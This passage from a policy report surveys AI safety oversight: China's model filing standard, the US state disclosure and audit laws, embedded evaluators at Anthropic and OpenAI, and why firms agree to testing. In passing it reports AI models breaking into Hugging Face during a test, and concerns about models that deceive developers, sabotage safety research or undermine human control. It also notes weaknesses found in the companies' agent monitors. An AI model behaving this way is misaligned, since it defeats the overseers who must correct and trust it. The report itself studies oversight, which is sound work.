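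### What the standard does not test

AISI and CAISI test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help with biological weapons. The Chinese standard tests whether a model produces content it shouldn't and whether the developer collected and labelled the training data properly. The tests overlap to some extent, because the questions a model should refuse could include one about making a weapon. But a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

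The 2024 document also included one sentence telling companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard that replaced it omits the sentence but adds a requirement to check models regularly for backdoors, which CAISI also looks for in foreign models.

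This gap matters more as Chinese models improve. In August 2026, Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. A model with that ability could meet every pass mark in the standard.

Regulators do not publish their own test questions, so they may test for more than the standard requires. However, everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the priority. Two years later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, also found that the authorities were concentrating on information security and content and paying much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control.

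### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Official guidance has been quicker than binding law to address those dangers. A governance framework of September 2025 covered weapons misuse, the spread of open models and loss of control, according to a summary of an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI was automating cyberattacks and starting to improve itself, and that people might lose the ability to predict and control its development. TC260 wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance, but presents it as a way to build consensus on good practice.

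China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The clause created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

State-backed testing has also expanded. In early 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But officials still take a broad view of safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, announced in July, meant to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

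That month President Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to the risk of losing control of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it still unclear whether Chinese leaders shared Western researchers' concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. None of these changes has yet added a dangerous-capability test to the standard that companies have to meet when they file.

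### Voluntary commitments and published results

Chinese companies have also made promises that go beyond the filing rules. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. These largely mirrored companies' international pledges, according to an analysis copied on Longterm Wiki. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round.

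The fullest response came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with results from evaluations of those risks. CAICT has also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI now runs its own monitoring platform. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the headlines on its *AI Safety in China*.

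Developers publish much less. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes models from before the pledge, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Even so, the low share suggests that neither the pledge nor the filing system has made public reporting normal. The filing system gives companies little reason to publish, since they report to the regulator.

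The companies show some signs of internal change. Concordia AI's headlines from October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and steps by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, to curb offensive hacking.

### Releasing weights at home and abroad

The filing duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures do not mention model weights, and posting them on a foreign website may not count as providing such a service. A developer could therefore let people worldwide, including CAISI, download and test a model before it has permission to run the model as a chatbot in China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first while they waited for their filing.

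Anyone who then uses those weights to run a public service in China probably has to file. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, says a company needs a full filing if it deploys an open model itself or fine-tunes one. The check therefore applies to whoever runs the service, and people who run the model on their own computers don't go through it.

The government may start to control model exports separately. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 officials were discussing limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. By late October China had new AI export controls, but Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

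### Wide participation in a narrow test

The system's main advantage is that a company cannot skip it and still sell openly to the Chinese public. Regulators see products before launch, including those from small firms that AISI and CAISI would never have time to test. They can also keep a service offline until its developer fixes a problem, which AISI cannot do. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) sees a similar aim behind CAISI's agreements, because action after release may come too late.

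Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a light registration scheme grew into a state veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may output. The standard supports this criticism, since its first group of risks includes harming the "national image". In introducing its translation of TC260's 2024 document, CSET linked the guidelines on questions about Chinese politics and history to the country's tightly censored internet. Some other requirements, such as those on privacy and discrimination, would be familiar in Europe.

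A passing result may also reflect preparation for the test more than safety. Developers write their own questions and grade their models' answers. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require them to keep separate questions for the final assessment. A model could therefore learn to handle the questions in the bank and still fail on new ones. The regulators' own tests reduce this problem, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Asia Society found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they may give little attention to anything the test leaves out.

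Regulators could use the same procedure to test for dangerous capabilities, because they already have early access to models and the power to stop a launch. They would need people who know how to run such tests, and enough time to do so. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up with filings and was considering limiting thorough reviews to high-risk models. The total number of filings has since grown more than sixfold.

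## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure duties and the first required audits

A government can require companies to evaluate their models without testing the models itself. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose the results of their risk assessments. None of these laws lets officials examine a model or stop its release. Illinois goes furthest by requiring an outside auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028.

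### How a company's own framework becomes binding

The developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The law requires the developer to follow the framework, so a developer that promises there to test hacking skill before every release breaks the law if it skips the test.

The company still chooses how much to promise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "very light-touch" because it set no particular standards. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve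 a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company may still report that no outsider took part, as it could under the Seoul pledge. But it now risks a penalty if it misleads the public about how it manages these risks.

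Normally every three months, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries may cover models that are not yet on sale.

### What the three laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definitions. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers publish a shorter report and still have to report serious incidents.

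| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
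| State's first summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and to help pay for running the scheme. A developer that fails to register can be charged $1,000 a day.

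These are small sums for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a state attorney general sued a developer, the damage to its reputation could matter more than the fine, especially if the lawsuit made internal documents public.

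### How the bills changed

California twice came close to adopting stricter rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, introduced a narrower one, SB 53, the next year. One draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million.

To meet objections, legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed assessments of internal use from the public reports and required companies to report some types of incident only when those incidents caused harm.

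Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and several trade associations opposed it or demanded amendments, according to McKay in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

New York also scaled back its bill. The original version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. It also dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

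The audit requirement stayed in Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. By then OpenAI had changed its approach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company backed the New York and Illinois laws under a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Large developers have an interest in this because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state.

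### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed what companies publish, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had frameworks before the law took effect. The legislature acknowledged in the law's text that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice.

The clearest change came at Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The company kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes the legal document as much thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If that is right, the prospect of enforcement gave Anthropic a reason to promise less. But Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, when it removed the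 core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken the document that binds it, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

That same month, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for models rated "high" risk for cybersecurity, and this was the first model to which OpenAI had given that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's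 wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence.

OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it explained it in the safety report released with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The state attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

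Google had a less prominent dispute with the same group. On 12 February it released a much improved Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, users had a new model for seven days before Google published a report on it. Whether this broke the law could depend on what counts as a "substantially modified" model, and SB 53 leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides that.

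### An incident that California's law did not cover

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report a serious incident in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI did file a report with the EU's AI Office.

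The law did not cover the hack because of how it defines a critical safety incident. The definition includes the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. It also includes harm from a catastrophe of the size described above. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Legislators had narrowed parts of this definition to win over opponents. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

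New York and Illinois adopted the same definition almost word for word, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference to an incident like this one. But New York's law lets the new office that will run it consider additional reporting requirements, which might allow the office to require reports of such incidents.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, but that it could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Legislators had little time to act on the request because the session was in its final days.

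### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the law's provisions on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether the framework covers ten required subjects and whether the developer followed it. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from these requirements, the reasons for it and how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

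Auditing a company is different from testing its model. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal records, checked whether it had run the tests it described, and judged whether its framework required the missing safeguards. Finding out whether the model could work independently for long periods would have required better tests. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but does not mention access to the model. A company can insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no notes.

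An annual audit will often come too late to affect a launch. The company has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state.

The Illinois law defines independence mainly in terms of money. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that has earned fees from testing a company's models could later audit that company. The European Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with developers before appointing them, but Illinois has no such rule.

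Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so there should be few audits. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm could hire them for the job. There will probably be enough firms willing to sign audit reports by 2028, but the specialists are scarcer, and many already work with developers.

The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In finance, auditors check a company's accounts against rules written by a separate expert body. Gallagher points out that AI has no equivalent body and that developers write the standards themselves. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document is easy to satisfy. As a remedy, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want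 and license private bodies to develop the technical methods.

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. That is a reasonable argument against writing technical tests into law, but not against audits. Even with a weak framework, an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust today.

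### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal one. The Trump administration has pressed for this and has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order sought to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws.

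In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have undergone audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois will require. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

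Congress had passed no such law by early December, so the state laws remained in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

If a federal standard leaves their laws in force, all three states can let developers meet some or all of their requirements by following equivalent federal rules. California and New York would accept federal rules on reporting incidents. Illinois would accept federal rules only if they also required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

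## Evaluators inside the companies: private agreements and proposals to require them

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no law required it. An embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's and can study how a company trains, tests and uses its models, a broader job than the audits in Illinois.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

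Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first commitment in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

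Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic's arrangement came first. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started to receive access to its internal systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

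OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organisation works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. Two of the four described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
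|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risk across the company | Whether models try to undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | No company veto | Public reports, including on the limits of its access | Public findings |
| Company's control over the text | Can redact non-public information | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

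Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and chosen credible partners. OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of keeping a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than giving them the same access as an employee.

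### What an evaluator can see from inside

An evaluator who receives only a finished model can try to provoke bad behaviour but cannot see where it came from. Apollo's team of six planned to examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining the people who control them, and whether models already do this when OpenAI uses them internally. The team also planned to check whether OpenAI's tests can bring out such behaviour and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

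Embedded evaluators can also speak to employees and follow decisions about how to build and release a model, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can therefore find out whether a worrying test result reached the people who decided whether to launch, and what they did about it.

METR had already tried part of this approach. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals without waiting for a product launch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called this a much more promising way to assess risks from misaligned models than evaluating one model at its release.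 During 2026, METR also found weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

The clearest example so far of what inside access adds concerns how a company interpreted its own data. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

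METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was about how to interpret Anthropic's internal records, so nobody could have discovered it by prompting Claude.

### How the terms affect what the public learns

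The scope of an agreement determines which questions an evaluator can answer, and Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about the scope of theirs in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, even a reassuring result would reveal little about how OpenAI's models behave in internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding.

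Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which probably made it easier for Meinke to complain. An evaluator without that right might have to publish a narrow result and let readers assume it had seen everything.

A short assignment creates a similar problem. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's alignment tests, and the company could change them soon afterwards. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, if it lasts, should allow comparisons over time.

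Redaction has had the largest visible effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

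METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

Anthropic had more formal control over a smaller review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so their reports can have more gaps.

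A short delay in publishing a finding matters less, because a company may need a few weeks to fix a security flaw before attackers read about it. A longer delay could keep the finding from the public until after the model it concerns has launched.

Payment also affects how much readers should trust a report. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, but also that there is no settled way to fund this work. METR says it has received model access and tokens from the companies it studies. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may find it harder than a nonprofit to publish a report that frightens customers.

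### Why the companies offered access

Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything. Some information would help malicious users, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read that material and report their conclusions.

Amodei also supported embedded evaluators because he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and he called them "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to do so. Anthropic could hardly ask its rivals to accept evaluators without accepting them itself. OpenAI made its pledge in response to Anthropic's, so competition between the two companies is the best-documented cause of that pledge.

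The companies were also under pressure that summer and autumn. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both companies had reported by late September that they were slowing reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety. Illinois had passed its audit law, and a draft bill in Congress had proposed audits too. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

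Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October.

The dates only partly support the idea that this pressure produced the agreements. The hearing came after both pledges, so it can't have prompted them, although it may have made them harder to abandon. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, long before the summer's incidents, so the incidents may have sped up something Anthropic was already moving towards.

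### Independence, confidentiality and security

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

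METR's November reports are some evidence that it isn't too friendly with Anthropic to criticise the company. METR said that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, and it told readers how much evidence the company had removed. OpenAI's protocols also provide for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. None of this resolves the concern about authority, because a private agreement doesn't protect METR from dismissal over an unwelcome report in the way that a bank's government supervisor is protected.

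Confidentiality is harder to settle because both sides have a good case. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information could "accelerate other AI developers" and that the company would not give it to the committee. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Anthropic's argument has some force, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the race between developers.

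Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Researchers at other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and it would be easier to tell which evaluators were competent and which were too lenient with the companies that gave them access. Cotra doubts that evaluators can do much "verifying" yet, because developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. On that view, the November redactions removed the most useful thing an embedded evaluator can produce at this stage.

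Security is the other objection to letting outsiders in. An evaluator who can see a developer's secrets is one more target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Having evaluators work on site reduces the risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI chose that arrangement.

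### Proposals to make it a legal duty

A law could stop a company from ending evaluators' access whenever it liked. Amodei called for one in a second essay at the end of November. White says the essay sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The plan would require frontier developers to have evaluators inside the company, along with risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

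Anthropic had been privately circulating a weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web. They also objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

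Hungary wants to place safety teams inside AI companies. These teams would presumably answer to the EU, so the objection that a developer chooses its own inspectors would not apply. They would also be permanent, unlike the evaluations that the European Commission can already order.

The AI Office is at an earlier stage. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see a company's internal-only models, training data and incident records. It also asks on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects its conclusions, a question METR and Anthropic had faced three weeks earlier.

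The workshop could matter even if the EU passes no new law. The AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and the Commission wants the experts' views on the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If the AI Office decided that some risks can't be properly assessed without an evaluator inside the company, it could argue that the Act already requires one. Developers would probably object, as they did to the outside testing in the Code of Practice.

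## Why firms take part: incentives, pressure and the costs of being tested

Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators into their offices though no law required it, while Meta refused to sign an EU code that most of its rivals accepted. Companies rarely give all their reasons for such decisions, so outsiders have to infer some from what the companies do and how firms in other industries have behaved.

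### What a developer gains

The best-documented benefit to firms from taking part is expert help. In 2025 government testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and both companies published accounts of how they fixed them. Such help is useful to a developer even if the public never hears about it.

Testing can also protect a company's reputation. When British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises, the company cited AISI's testing in its defence.

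Companies also gain the goodwill of governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the discussions as saying that the American review framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Goodwill might bring a developer government contracts, quicker clearance for a launch or, since June 2026, some protection from export controls. These benefits are inferred, because no company has published a calculation of what goodwill is worth to it.

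A company that takes part early may also help write the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the American framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, objected that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

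Finally, a company may be able to use the same paperwork in several countries. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that developers will adopt EU-style evaluation reports worldwide if that costs less than preparing a separate package for each government. This would require regulators to agree on what a report must contain, which Christoph was still urging them to do in February 2026.

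### What testing costs a developer

Delay is the easiest cost to see, and OpenAI objected publicly when the US government's request held back GPT-5.6.

Developers also worry about leaks. The American framework was supposed to include terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to Axios, which suggests that companies were reluctant to hand over their models without them.

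A company that helps one government test its models can annoy another. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI did. Stan quoted the reason as "because they're American companies".

The biggest risk of being tested is probably a damaging result, which could delay a launch, frighten customers or give officials grounds to restrict a model. It could also create legal liability if a court treated a written warning as proof that the developer knew of a danger. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show that they could make money, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A bad report at that time could have been very expensive.

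### A simple model of the decision

One inequality can combine these gains and costs. A developer takes part if:

**help + reputation + expected sanction avoided > delay + leak risk + (h × cost of a bad result)**

Here h is the chance that evaluators find something damaging. The expected sanction is the penalty for refusing multiplied by the chance that the government imposes it. Reputation here includes the government's goodwill and the firm's influence over the rules.

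Suppose three developers face the same benefits and drawbacks, in invented units: +20 for help, +10 for reputation, −5 each for delay and leak risk, and −100 for a bad result. They differ only in h.

| Chance of a bad result (h) | Gains without a sanction | Costs | No sanction | Expected sanction of 30 | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 20 | Joins | Joins | None |
| 0.3 | 30 | 40 | Stays out | Joins | More than 10 |
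| 0.6 | 30 | 70 | Stays out | Stays out | More than 40 |

Without a sanction, only developers with an h below 0.2 take part. An expected sanction of 30 raises that limit to 0.5, which brings in the second developer but not the third. The third takes part only if the expected sanction is more than 40, which requires a penalty above 400 if the government punishes only one refusal in ten.

Under a voluntary scheme, the riskiest developer stays out longest. The scheme could produce good results for years simply because the developers with the worst models never joined. Customers and journalists can counteract this by treating a refusal as a bad sign, which harms the developer's reputation. But they first have to know who refused, and the British government does not routinely say which models AISI is testing.

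The model covers only the decision to join. A developer that has joined can still lower its chance of a bad result by giving evaluators less time or a more limited version of its AI system. In the example, cutting that chance, h, by 0.1 is worth 10, as much as the gain in reputation.

### Evidence from older voluntary programmes

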